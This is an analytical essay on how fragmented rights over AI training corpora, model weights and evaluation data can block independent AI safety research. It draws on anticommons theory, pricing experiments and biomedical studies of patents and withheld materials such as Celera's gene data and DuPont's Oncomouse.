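# Fragmented rights over data and model weights as a barrier to independent AI safety research

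## What outside safety researchers need and who can refuse it

Independent safety researchers study the risks of AI systems whose developers neither employ nor direct them. They work at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes, where they look for dangerous abilities, probe safeguards and check what companies claim about their products. Most of the material they need belongs to others. Developers build large language models from text that millions of people wrote, often keep the finished models on their own servers, and test them partly with questions that outside groups wrote. Copyright, database rights, trade secrecy, privacy law and contracts all apply to this material, and different parties often hold the rights.

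Independence requires more than staying off the developer's payroll. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) also require that evaluators use their own judgement about methods, publish without undue influence from the developer or their infrastructure supplier, and have the means to run, repeat and sustain their tests. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Legal permission matters in much the same way as computing power, because a team that chooses its own question may still have no lawful way to answer it.

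A university team might study a commercial chat model whose inner workings the company keeps secret. The model seems to contain considerable knowledge of dangerous biology. The team wants to know whether that knowledge comes from identifiable documents, and whether a published safety test was in the training data. If it was, the test results can mislead in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, while one trained on a test of refusals looks safer than it is.

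### Training corpora, weights and evaluation data

Tracing a model's behaviour to particular documents requires searching its training corpus, the collection of text, images or other data from which it learned. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses that data to find every stretch of a model's answer that occurs word for word in the corpus. It first sorts every tail of the corpus text (everything from a given position to the end) alphabetically, so that one lookup finds the longest match from any starting word. It then keeps the rarest matches and fetches up to ten documents for each. A search of 3.2 billion documents takes about 4.5 seconds. The method would work for any model whose operator has the whole corpus.

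Liu and colleagues warn that a match is a lead, not proof that the document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also joins overlapping matches, which sometimes produces a passage that appears nowhere in the corpus. The newer tool in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) avoids this flaw. Short answers are even harder to trace. In the experiments of *DebugLM* (2026), keyword search traced none of a model's answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for weapons, to the right source. Better proof comes from removing documents before training and checking whether the knowledge disappears too. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), this kind of filtering left general knowledge intact but reduced scores on fill-in-the-blank questions, used as a proxy for biological-threat knowledge, to chance. A full answer to the university team's question about origins would therefore require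 the corpus, the training code and enough computing power to train the model again.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Researchers need the weights, or an interface that exposes what they compute, to examine the model's internal activity, meaning the intermediate values between question and answer. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), researchers who can read and alter those values may find dangerous abilities that questioning misses. With this access, the university team could check whether a model that declines to answer a question still has the knowledge to answer it.

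Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence. That permits this kind of study, but the training data may still be unavailable. The French company Mistral released the weights of its 7B model but declined to describe the training data, citing competition (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*, 2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen companies transparency scores out of 100. The overall mean was about 41, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30.

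Evaluation data are the test questions, user conversations and test records that people use to measure a model's behaviour. To check directly whether a test leaked into training, a researcher needs both the test and the training corpus. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues had both for Ai2's Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, verbatim in one of the training datasets, an error that Ai2 has since fixed. They also found training items that pose the same problem in different words for 76% of the problems in one programming test and every problem in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded items.

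Developers can run such checks on their own data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a search of the models' later-stage training data that led to the removal of 20,671 samples (about 0.09% of the total) because they matched questions in 22 of 30 benchmarks. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies disclose, and no company in the index of Wan and colleagues adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

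Statistical tests for benchmark contamination are so far a poor substitute for access to the training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 trials gave the right answer. The most useful of the three compares a model's familiarity with the test questions to its familiarity with similar questions it has certainly never seen, but it can raise a false alarm if the two sets differ in style. Another technique, reviewed in *Excess Separability* (2026), checks whether a model rates the published order of the questions as more likely than a shuffled one. It misses paraphrases and questions that leaked one at a time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that a finding of "no contamination detected" depends on the method and access used, and does not prove that the corpus is clean.

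### From the chat window to the corpus

Researchers using a chat window have the same access as customers. That is enough to test the safeguards around a released product, but the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits can keep samples too small for reliable statistical conclusions.

A programming interface (API) lets software send a model thousands of questions under controlled settings. By special arrangement, evaluators may also see the model's written reasoning or query a version without refusal training. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues class all of this as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs, and no amount of sampling covers everything a user might type.

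Grey-box access adds partial views of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Evaluators can use these probabilities to measure a tendency directly instead of asking the same question hundreds of times, and the leak detectors that Zarzecki and colleagues tested depend on them. Developers have a reason to hesitate to share them, because outsiders can use them to work out parts of the model's design. Fine-tuning, or further training on the researcher's own examples, can draw out knowledge that refusals conceal.

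White-box access lets researchers see all of a model's internal activity and change its training objective. It does not require a copy of the weights, because an interface can expose the internal values while the weights stay on the company's servers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes the training corpus as "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, logs and internal documents, so a team could have complete white-box access without the corpus. That team could show that the model holds dangerous knowledge but would not know where the knowledge came from. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three degrees of disclosure about training data. The lowest covers excluded topics and sources; the next adds the proportion of material with dangerous uses; the fullest adds the detailed composition of the data and controlled querying. Only the querying would let the university team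 trace the knowledge to its source, and it would not give them a copy of the data.

In practice, outside researchers get far less access than this. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data or model internals, and that developers decided what access to give them. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had hosted short on-site assessments, and both chief executives had promised more (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Most outside testing was still done through an API.

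### Six legal claims

Copyright protects original expression, such as an article, a photograph or a piece of code, but not facts or ideas. It arises automatically, so a corpus scraped from the web contains works owned by an enormous number of people. Analysing a work by computer normally involves copying it, which requires the owner's permission or a legal exception. Many countries have a text-and-data-mining exception that allows copying for this purpose, while the United States relies on the looser doctrine of fair use. Courts are still deciding how both apply to AI training.

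The European database right lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, if the database took substantial investment to make. It can cover a collection of facts even when no single item has copyright. The United States has no equivalent.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The law forbids obtaining it improperly or disclosing it in breach of a duty. People may generally work it out from a product they lawfully have, unless a contract prohibits it. The risk of a lawsuit is seldom the main obstacle for researchers, because the holder can refuse to give them the material.

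Data protection law governs information about identifiable people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who collects, stores or shares such information needs a legal basis, such as consent. No single owner can waive the law for everyone whose information is in a corpus.

Contracts bind only those who agree to them, but they can forbid almost anything, including tests and publications that no property right restricts. They include terms of service, dataset licences and confidentiality agreements. When a term forbids something copyright law would otherwise allow, lawyers call this contract override.

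Anticircumvention law, which in the United States is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The bypass itself is the violation, so in some courts a researcher can be liable even if the copying it allowed would have been lawful.

| Claim | What it covers | Usual holder | Acts it can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Original text, images, code | Authors, publishers | Copying, sharing, publishing long extracts |
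| Database right | Investment in a collection | Whoever compiled it | Copying or sharing a substantial part |
| Trade secret | Guarded information: weights, data mix, internal tests | Developer, data supplier | Improper copying, sharing, publishing |
| Data protection | Information about identifiable people | The people concerned; regulators enforce | Copying, keeping, sharing, publishing without a legal basis |
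| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed | Developer, dataset host, data supplier | Any of these acts, and testing |
| Anticircumvention law | Technical locks on copyrighted works | Owner of the locked work | Bypassing the lock to copy or test |

Publishing a corpus does not remove these claims. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025), a former Ai2 lawyer, argues that open datasets can breach copyright, website terms, licences and privacy law just as closed ones can. He proposes a narrow exemption for non-commercial research, on strict conditions.

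### The permissions that one team might need

For its two questions, the university team might have to ask all of the following:

- The developer, for an account whose terms tolerate questions about dangerous biology. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms ruled out independent tests for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning.
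- The developer again, for word probabilities, fine-tuning, or a version of the model without refusal training.
- The developer, for internal activity or the weights, probably under a confidentiality agreement.
- The developer, for a search of the corpus and for consent to publish what the search turns up.
- Companies that licensed text to the developer, if their contracts bar it from showing that text to third parties.
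- Authors and publishers, for copying their documents into a searchable index and quoting matched passages at length, where no exception applies.
- Compilers of datasets, for extracting a substantial part in Europe or for uses outside the dataset's licence.
- Website operators, if the team tries to rebuild part of the corpus by collecting pages itself and meets terms of use or technical locks.
- The university's own ethics board and data protection officer, on behalf of people whom the documents describe or whose conversations with the model ended up in the training data. Some of those people may have to consent.
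- The authors of the safety test, for use outside its licence and for unpublished questions of the same kind, which the better leak detector needs for comparison.

These refusals differ greatly in force. A developer that will not allow a search of its corpus is a single gatekeeper, because the team then cannot answer either question directly, even if the authors, compilers and websites all agree. If the developer allows the search, the other claims start to matter, and the project could become an anticommons, in which several owners can each forbid the use. The team could avoid the developer's veto by studying an OLMo model, whose corpus is already public, but it would then learn where OLMo's knowledge came from, which may reveal little about the model that the company's customers use.

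## How several separate owners can block one project

In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, the legal scholar Heller (1998) described how a resource may go unused when too many owners can each keep others out, even though everyone would gain from its use. This is the reverse of the more familiar problem of overuse, in which herders who share an open pasture put out too many animals and ruin it.

Heller's main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where many storefronts stood empty while traders sold from busy kiosks on the pavement. Rights over commercial buildings had passed from the Soviet state to many owners, users and regulators, and Heller identified thirteen official or semi-official bodies that helped decide how a building could be used. Anyone who wanted to open a shop needed the agreement of several of them. Heller warned that reassembling such scattered rights can be "brutal and slow".

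Moscow may have been a poor example. Sawers, in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, argues that scarce credit, taxes, corruption and organised crime explain the kiosks better than fragmented ownership does. A kiosk takes little capital, and a very small business can partly escape tax inspectors and extortionists. His best evidence is that informal traders also dominate retail in most low-income countries, few of which have ownership as divided as Moscow's. This doesn't refute the logic of the anticommons, but it shows how easily an observer can mistake the reason a resource is idle. The mistake matters because property reform does not help a shopkeeper who cannot get a loan. Similarly, a training corpus may go unsearched by outsiders because it has too many owners, but the cause could also be one unwilling company or a cautious university lawyer.

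In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), Heller and fellow legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg applied the idea to biomedical research. They argued that patents on early discoveries could hold up the treatments and tests that build on them. A company developing a genetic test might need licences for several stretches of one chromosome, each from a different patent holder.

Heller and Eisenberg gave three reasons why owners might not strike a deal, even though a blocked project earns them nothing. First, every licence requires time and legal fees, which the developer has to spend before it knows whether the product will work. Second, the owners want different things, and a university, a government agency and a drug company may not agree on what is fair. Third, owners tend to overvalue their own share, each believing that its patent is the one that matters. A chapter in the National Academies'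 *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003) reports 70 interviews that tested the prediction.

### Why separate owners charge too much

*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) presents a small economic model of the idea, in which a vacant lot next to a village would make a convenient car park. Drivers who do not use it can park a mile away. Two people control the lot. One sells green tickets and the other sells red tickets, and a driver needs one of each to enter. Each seller sets a price without consulting the other.

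Suppose A drivers would park if entry were free, and each unit added to the total price deters one of them. The number who park, Q, is then A minus the sum of the ticket prices. A seller who charges p earns p × Q. If she raises her price by one small unit, she gains that unit from each of the Q drivers who still come but loses p from the one who leaves, so she keeps raising it until p equals Q. Every seller does the same, so with n sellers each ticket costs Q and a full set costs nQ. Then Q = A − nQ, so Q = A/(n + 1), which is also the price of each ticket.

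With A = 100, the results are as follows:

| Owners | Price of each ticket | Price of a full set | Drivers who park | Owners' joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

As the number of owners grows, each ticket gets cheaper but the full set gets more expensive. An owner who raises her price also drives away the other owners' customers, and she has no reason to count their loss. Together, the owners earn less than a single owner would. Two owners could merge, cut the total price from 66.7 to 50, and earn more between them, and more drivers would park. Buchanan and Yoon simply assume that something prevents such a deal.

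In the car park model, a single owner who admits 50 cars makes the best use of the lot because cars crowd each other, but searches of a training corpus hardly interfere with one another. If demand were the same and searches took almost no resources to run, the best number would be close to 100, and a single owner charging 50 would shut out half of the worthwhile ones. Reducing many owners to one therefore improves access but does not make it good.

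Experiments suggest that people price at least as badly as the model predicts. In *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, Depoorter and Vanneste told students in Belgium that they each owned one of five $50 parts, and asked what they would charge a buyer. The average demand was about $65 when the buyer needed two parts and $100 when the buyer needed all five, which comes to $500 for a set worth $250. In another version, the students knew how much the buyer stood to gain. For gains between $300 and $10,000, each asked for about a quarter of the gain, so five owners together demanded more than all of it.

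Uncertain projects fared much worse. When the buyer had only a one-in-ten chance of any gain, each student asked for about 14% of the best possible outcome, so the five demands totaled seven times the project's expected value. That is discouraging for research, where most projects are uncertain. However, these were opening demands, and real owners might have accepted less.

*A “More-is-Better” heuristic in anticommons dilemmas* (De Kwaadsteniet, Gross and van Dijk, 2023) reports a later experiment, played for real money, in which one buyer tried to assemble a four-piece puzzle from two sellers over 20 rounds. Only the complete puzzle earned the buyer anything. The buyer failed to get it in 42% of rounds when each seller held two pieces, and in 63% when one held three and the other held one. The sellers with three pieces asked for more, although the single piece was just as necessary. Failures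 became rarer as the players gained experience, which may help companies that trade licences every month more than a university team that asks once.

Buchanan and Yoon's model also implies that too many vetoes waste exactly as much value as too many users with free access. But in the experiments reported in *From ‘Tragedy’ to ‘Disaster’* (Parisi, Vanneste and colleagues, 2006), people behaved more opportunistically when they held vetoes, and the risk of underuse was greater than the matching risk of overuse.

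### When everyone has to agree

Many owners of research material agree, refuse or do not answer, without ever naming a price. If each of n owners agrees with probability q, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them agree is qⁿ. With 100 owners who are each 99% likely to agree, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a project that needs all of them would fail nearly two times in three. With ten such owners the chance of full agreement is 90%, and with a thousand it is less than one in 20,000.

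Website owners probably do not decide independently. In *The Third Enclosure Movement*, Katyal, Morten and Dean describe sites restricting access in response to the same AI companies, so their refusals have a common cause. Suppose that all 100 owners agree 95% of the time, and that in the other 5% a scandal makes each only 80% likely to agree. An average owner still agrees 99% of the time, but the chance that all 100 agree is about 95%, rather than the 37% it would be if they decided independently. Shared causes concentrate refusals in fewer projects, so more projects face none. But a project that coincides with a scandal faces about 20 refusals, so persuading one owner would not be enough to unblock it.

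Owners can also react to one another. If the large publishers accept standard terms, smaller ones may follow. But an owner who knows that all the others have signed has strong leverage to demand more.

The calculation also assumes that the project needs every owner's permission, which is often false. If permission from any 95 of the 100 is enough, the team's chance of success rises above 99.9%, even if the owners decide independently. Whether 95 are enough depends on the research question. A search of 95% of a corpus may well find the document that a model's answer came from, but it cannot show that a safety test was absent from the training data, because the test might be in the missing 5%.

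### What the models leave out

Drivers who value a space in the car park can pay for it, but independent safety research mostly benefits people who will never hear of the project, and the team's budget doesn't depend on that benefit. If a finding would be worth a million dollars to the public but the team has only $5,000 to spend on permissions, two owners who ask for $3,000 each will stop the work. Owners may even set harsher terms for small projects. In one of Depoorter and Vanneste's experiments, each of the five students asked for about 35% of the gain when the stakes were small and 14 to 19% when they were larger.

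More seriously, Buchanan and Yoon consider only owners who want money and will therefore always sell at some price. A developer may refuse a search of its corpus because the results could embarrass it, help a competitor or give authors evidence for a lawsuit. No sum a university could offer would make up for those risks. Such a refusal would block the project even if the developer were the only owner.

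Buchanan and Yoon give the example of a proposed resort in Sardinia that needed permits from a tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and a wildlife agency. Officials like these do not keep the fees, and some may sincerely oppose the project. They wrote that a "genuine zealot" may not respond to compensation, so the mergers and contracts that would normally solve the problem may never happen.

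### Four tests

A project may be blocked by an anticommons, in which several owners can each refuse permission, by a single gatekeeper, or by fear caused by unclear law. In the last case, nobody has refused permission and the research may well be lawful, but the team cannot afford to find out in court. Four questions help distinguish these cases.

In an anticommons, projects that need twenty permissions should fail more often than similar projects that need two. Testing this requires a comparison, as it did with Moscow's kiosks. If developers guard a corpus of their own or public-domain text as closely as one full of other people's work, the number of owners is not the obstacle. Mistral, for example, gave competition as its reason for secrecy, rather than authors' rights.

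Merging the owners should help if the problem is the number of separate negotiations. In *Copyright Thicket and President Trump's AI Training Data Solution*, Crouch writes that the copyrights over training text could require millions of licences, and suggests collective licensing as a solution. He accepts President Trump's claim that paying for every article and book is "not doable" only if developers have to negotiate with each owner separately. But a merger doesn't help when a company refuses to open its files, and it can make things worse if the merged owner is hostile.

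**Would one party's consent suffice?** If the work could go ahead once one party agreed, that party is a single gatekeeper. A refusal alone is little evidence of this, because any owner in an anticommons can also block a project. Developers are well placed to be single gatekeepers. Solow Niederman (2026) observes that a leading developer can argue both that data are public enough to scrape and that they are private enough to keep from outside scrutiny.

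Immunity from suit would stop owners from suing a research team, but it would not make anyone hand over a file. It is therefore enough only for a team that already has the material and is afraid to use it. AI companies have faced the same legal uncertainty on a far larger scale. They trained on copyrighted text without licences and pleaded fair use when the owners sued, a risk that a university department can rarely take.

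| Question | Anticommons | Single gatekeeper | Unclear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does refusal grow with the number of owners? | Yes | No | Hardly: one possible plaintiff is enough to cause fear |
| Would merging the owners help? | Usually | No | A little: the team would know whom to ask |
| Would one party's consent suffice? | No | Yes | No one's consent may be needed |
| Would immunity from suit suffice? | Only if the team can get the material | Not if the gatekeeper holds the material | Yes |

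Legal immunity can unblock a project whether the obstacle is an anticommons, where several owners can each refuse permission, or fear of unclear law. Knowing that immunity would help therefore doesn't show which obstacle is present. It helps to find out whether anyone has asked the owners. If the team wrote to forty publishers and six refused, owners are blocking the project. If its lawyers advised against writing at all, uncertainty about the law is the more likely cause.

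### The university team's project

Searching the developer's corpus is the most direct way to learn where the model's knowledge of dangerous biology came from and whether the safety test leaked. The developer could run that search on its own servers and report the matches, and its consent would be enough unless a contract with a text supplier forbade the search. The developer alone controls access to those servers, so the team would not gain access if every author in the corpus joined one society or if a law protected the team from lawsuits.

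If the team wants its own searchable copy of the documents or wants to publish long extracts, however, complete agreement becomes less likely with every author or publisher whose permission it needs. Merging the owners would help, as would legal immunity or a more modest plan, such as publishing short quotations and a description of each source.

If the developer refuses, the team could try to rebuild part of the corpus from the web. It would then have to deal with many website owners, but it could leave out the sites of any who refused. Immunity would protect the team from claims over copying but would not give it access to paywalled pages. The collection would still be a guess at what the developer had used.

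To test for leaked questions with the better statistical method, the team needs word probabilities from the developer and unpublished questions from the group that wrote the safety test. Either one can block the work by refusing. The group probably wants to know whether its test still works, but the developer may have little to gain from a check.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs permission from the developer, who is 10% likely to agree, and from ten other owners, who are each 95% likely to agree independently. The chance of getting all eleven permissions is about 6%. A licensing scheme that made the ten others certain to agree would raise it only to 10%. If the developer were 90% likely to agree and the others were unchanged, it would be about 54%. In this example, the team should put its effort into getting the developer's permission.

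## What patents and withheld materials did to biomedical research

If Heller and Eisenberg were right that patents on early discoveries block research, scientists should be dropping projects because of them. John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen, who conducted the 70 interviews published in 2003, found many such patents but little sign that they kept academics from using the knowledge. The question had become more pressing in 2002, when a US appeals court made clear in *Madey v. Duke* that universities have no general research exemption from patent law. A laboratory that uses a patented method without a licence can therefore be liable even if its purpose is purely academic.

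### Patents ignored, materials refused

In late 2004 Walsh and Cohen, now joined by Charlene Cho, surveyed 414 biomedical researchers at US universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutes. The ruling had barely changed their habits. Only 5% regularly checked whether patents covered the knowledge they were using, and only 2% had started checking since the ruling. Of the 381 who answered whether they had used patented knowledge in the past two years, 32 believed they had. Four of those 32 had changed their approach and five had lost more than a month on an experiment, but none had abandoned a line of research and almost none had paid a fee.

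Difficulty getting physical materials, such as cell lines, proteins and mice, hindered research more than patents did. Other laboratories had refused 19% of the researchers' most recent requests. In a typical year, one researcher in six had a project delayed by more than a month because another academic was slow to send materials, and about one in 14 abandoned a project because another academic never sent them. These figures may be too high, since suppliers reported only about half as many refusals as requesters did, but even half would be far more than the effect of patents.

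The same team also surveyed 93 scientists working on three proteins of great commercial interest, on which drug companies, small biotechnology firms and universities all held patents. Of the studies here, this comes closest to a direct test of the anticommons, because these scientists faced many patents and several kinds of owner. Patents mattered only slightly more to them. In the past two years, 3% had stopped a project because of a patent, while 30% had not received the last material they asked for.

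Walsh and colleagues then examined what made a refusal more likely. Requesters were refused more often if they had many competing laboratories or asked for a drug. Whether a patent covered the material made no detectable difference. Among suppliers, scientists with business interests refused more often, as did those who received many requests relative to their budget. Walsh said in The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* that "the problem is not patents per se" and blamed competition, the wish to publish first and commercial interests.

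Lei, Juneja and Wright (2009), in *Patents versus patenting*, disagreed about the cause. They surveyed agricultural biologists at three University of California campuses and the University of Arizona, and received 85 useful replies. Most of these scientists also ignored patents, and 77 had not checked for a patent in five years. But 34 of them reported a total of 97 delays in getting research tools, lasting almost nine months on average. Access problems affected projects in other ways on 53 further occasions. The scientists found an equivalent tool in 14 of these cases, used a worse one in 20, never started the research in 14, and abandoned it in five.

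Lei and colleagues argue that patents themselves rarely stop scientists, but that universities' pursuit of patents does, because it leads them to require material transfer agreements before sharing samples. These contracts can limit what the recipient does with the material, who else may have it and what the recipient may publish. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave US universities the patent rights to inventions made with federal money, and administrators have since had a reason to insist on such contracts even for material that nobody has patented yet. Transfers between universities under an agreement typically took four months. The researchers examined 17 access problems in detail and judged that at least ten arose because universities and governments were protecting their financial interests. Only one of the 17 involved an academic rival who withheld material.

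The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, requests that involved a transfer agreement were more likely to succeed, which seems to show that the agreements weren't the obstacle. Lei and colleagues reply that a supplier who sends a contract has probably already decided to cooperate, which seems plausible. Their own case rests partly on the impressions of 85 people, from a survey that three-quarters of the recipients didn't answer. More than half of the respondents said that access had become harder over five years, while only 6% thought that scientific competition had increased. A National Academies report notes that the effects of intellectual property are hard to separate from those of growing competition for scientific reputation.

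Both surveys may also undercount the harm from patents. A scientist who avoids a heavily patented field when choosing a topic may not remember this as a blocked project. Lei and colleagues add that a two-year window, like the one Walsh and colleagues used, tends to miss the longest delays. Only 32 people in the main sample knew they had used patented knowledge. Even if patents made 5% of such people drop a project, a group that small would include no cases about one time in five.

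### Following the research instead of asking the researchers

Economists have tried to avoid these problems by measuring what happened to later work. *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2007) uses the fact that scientists often publish a discovery years before they receive a patent on it. Other researchers can cite the paper before and after the patent is granted, so economists can compare citations to the same paper in the two periods.

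Murray and Stern studied 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999, of which 169 led to a US patent, on average about three years after publication. After the patent was granted, citations to the article fell roughly 10 to 20% below the level expected from its age and the trend among similar articles. In the working-paper version of the study, they put the fall at 9 to 17% and suggest that between one in 11 and one in six of the researchers who would have built on the article may have given up a project. The gap grew to more than 25% four years after the grant.

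This calculation assumes that patented and unpatented articles would otherwise have aged in the same way. In the raw figures, the articles with patents started with 15 to 18% more citations than the others and lost that lead by the fourth or fifth year. The figures would look much the same if commercially attractive discoveries simply went out of date faster. The result is also hard to reconcile with the surveys, because if only one scientist in 20 checks for patents, it is unclear how a patent grant could deter one in ten. Companies and university lawyers may notice the grant and warn scientists, or part of the fall may have nothing to do with patents.

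Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no such fall for human genes. They linked the gene sequences named in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to data on later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so comparing them directly with unpatented genes would be misleading. After correcting for this in two ways, they concluded that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later work, though a few individual patents could still have done serious damage.

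Evidence from the courts, by contrast, suggests that some patents do hold back later work. The US appeals court that hears patent cases assigns judges at random, so whether a disputed patent survives depends partly on luck. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) used this randomness to estimate what happens when a patent is invalidated, and found that later citations to it rose by 50% on average. The effect was strong in computers, electronics and medical instruments but absent in drugs and chemicals. It came entirely from patents that large owners lost, after which small firms did more follow-on work. However, patents that reach an appeals court are probably ones that both sides considered worth an expensive fight, so ordinary patents may have less effect.

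### Celera's genes

In the late 1990s, the company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. The public project posted its results openly, while Celera protected its data by contract. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that only Celera had sequenced when both sides published drafts in 2001. Anyone who wanted the data had to promise not to redistribute or commercialise it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of these genes also had to negotiate a licence. These terms ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

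By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Some of this gap existed because the public project had targeted the medically promising genes first, so Williams also followed individual genes over time. She found that publications rose in the first year after a gene became free.

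She then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but less was known about the later group for years, and the data are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research. Across her tests, Williams estimates that Celera's protection reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

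Scientific papers suffered too, even though Celera formally allowed academics to use the data for non-commercial research, perhaps partly because scientists were unsure what they had agreed to. One told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have avoided the data because they hoped to commercialise their work later.

Williams points out that scientists put off by Celera's terms may have studied other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than her estimate, or not at all. Celera's entry may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. Her figures show the harm the restrictions did once the data existed, but not whether the world would have been better off without Celera.

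### DuPont's mouse

In the early 1980s, Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard engineered the Oncomouse, a mouse highly prone to cancer. They published the work in 1984, and the US patent followed in 1988. DuPont, which had helped fund Leder's laboratory, held the exclusive licence. According to Murray and Stern, the company demanded a share of the income from anything discovered with the mouse, wanted to review papers before publication, and restricted the common practice of passing mice on to colleagues.

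The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first backed the non-profit Jackson Laboratory as a central supplier of the mice, but DuPont's terms still applied. In 1999 the NIH and DuPont agreed on easier terms for NIH-supported research. Companies still had to buy a commercial licence.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research using engineered mice covered by the NIH agreements with research using engineered mice that were not covered. After the agreements opened access, more new researchers entered the field, and they explored a wider range of questions. According to Williams, an early version of the study found that citations rose by 20 to 40%. Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new mice, although the obvious argument against opening access is that people will stop making mice if they can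 no longer control them.

The mouse and Celera cases are the best evidence that restrictions on access slowed academic science. Celera and DuPont both gave academics access, but on terms that some found unclear or unacceptable. Conditions like DuPont's were fairly common in ordinary exchanges of materials. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 26% of transfer agreements restricted publication, as did 70% of those for drugs.

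### Why the results differ

A patent discloses how an invention works, so a reader can often use the invention without telling the owner. Lei and colleagues note that industrial patent holders often tolerate such use by academics. The scientists know this, and one told them that "even if I broke the law, nothing would happen to me." Eisenberg, who had helped to start the debate, returned to it in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* (2008). Ignoring the owner is harder when a scientist needs a particular mouse, because the owner may be the only source.

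| Study | What the owner controlled | Could an academic go ahead without the owner? | What happened to later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampat and Williams | Patents on genes | Usually | No important change |
| Murray and Stern | Patents on published discoveries | Often | Citations fell 10 to 20% after the grant |
| Galasso and Schankerman | Patents in many industries | Not tested; the gains came from small firms | Citations rose 50% after a court struck the patent down |
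| Williams | A gene database, by contract | Only by waiting for the public version | 20 to 30% less while the contract applied, with lasting effects |
| Murray and colleagues | Mice, by patent and licence | Rarely | More new researchers and more varied work once terms eased |

Two of the three patent studies did find an effect, so the pattern is not perfect. But in the two studies of the human genome, patents on genes made little difference to later work, while a contract that controlled access to gene data reduced it by a fifth or more. These two studies used different methods and different sets of genes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

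None of these five studies compared projects that needed many owners' permission with projects that needed only one owner's. Celera and DuPont were each a single company, and Lei and colleagues state that their respondents did not encounter an anticommons. The biomedical evidence therefore shows much more clearly that a single gatekeeper can slow research than that many owners can.

Diagnostic testing is the main exception to the rule that scientists can ignore patents. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that owners are more likely to assert their patents, and researchers more likely to give in, when the research is also a commercial service. The best-known dispute involved Myriad Genetics, which used its patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, to stop other laboratories from offering tests. Certain mutations in these genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.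 A clinical laboratory cannot hide a test that it sells to hospitals, and each sale may take a customer from the patent holder.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA, and competitors soon began to offer BRCA tests. But the ruling did not require Myriad to share the private database of mutations it had built over years of testing patients. Competitors could now read a patient's genes, but they had less evidence than Myriad about whether a rare mutation was dangerous.

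### From laboratories to AI models

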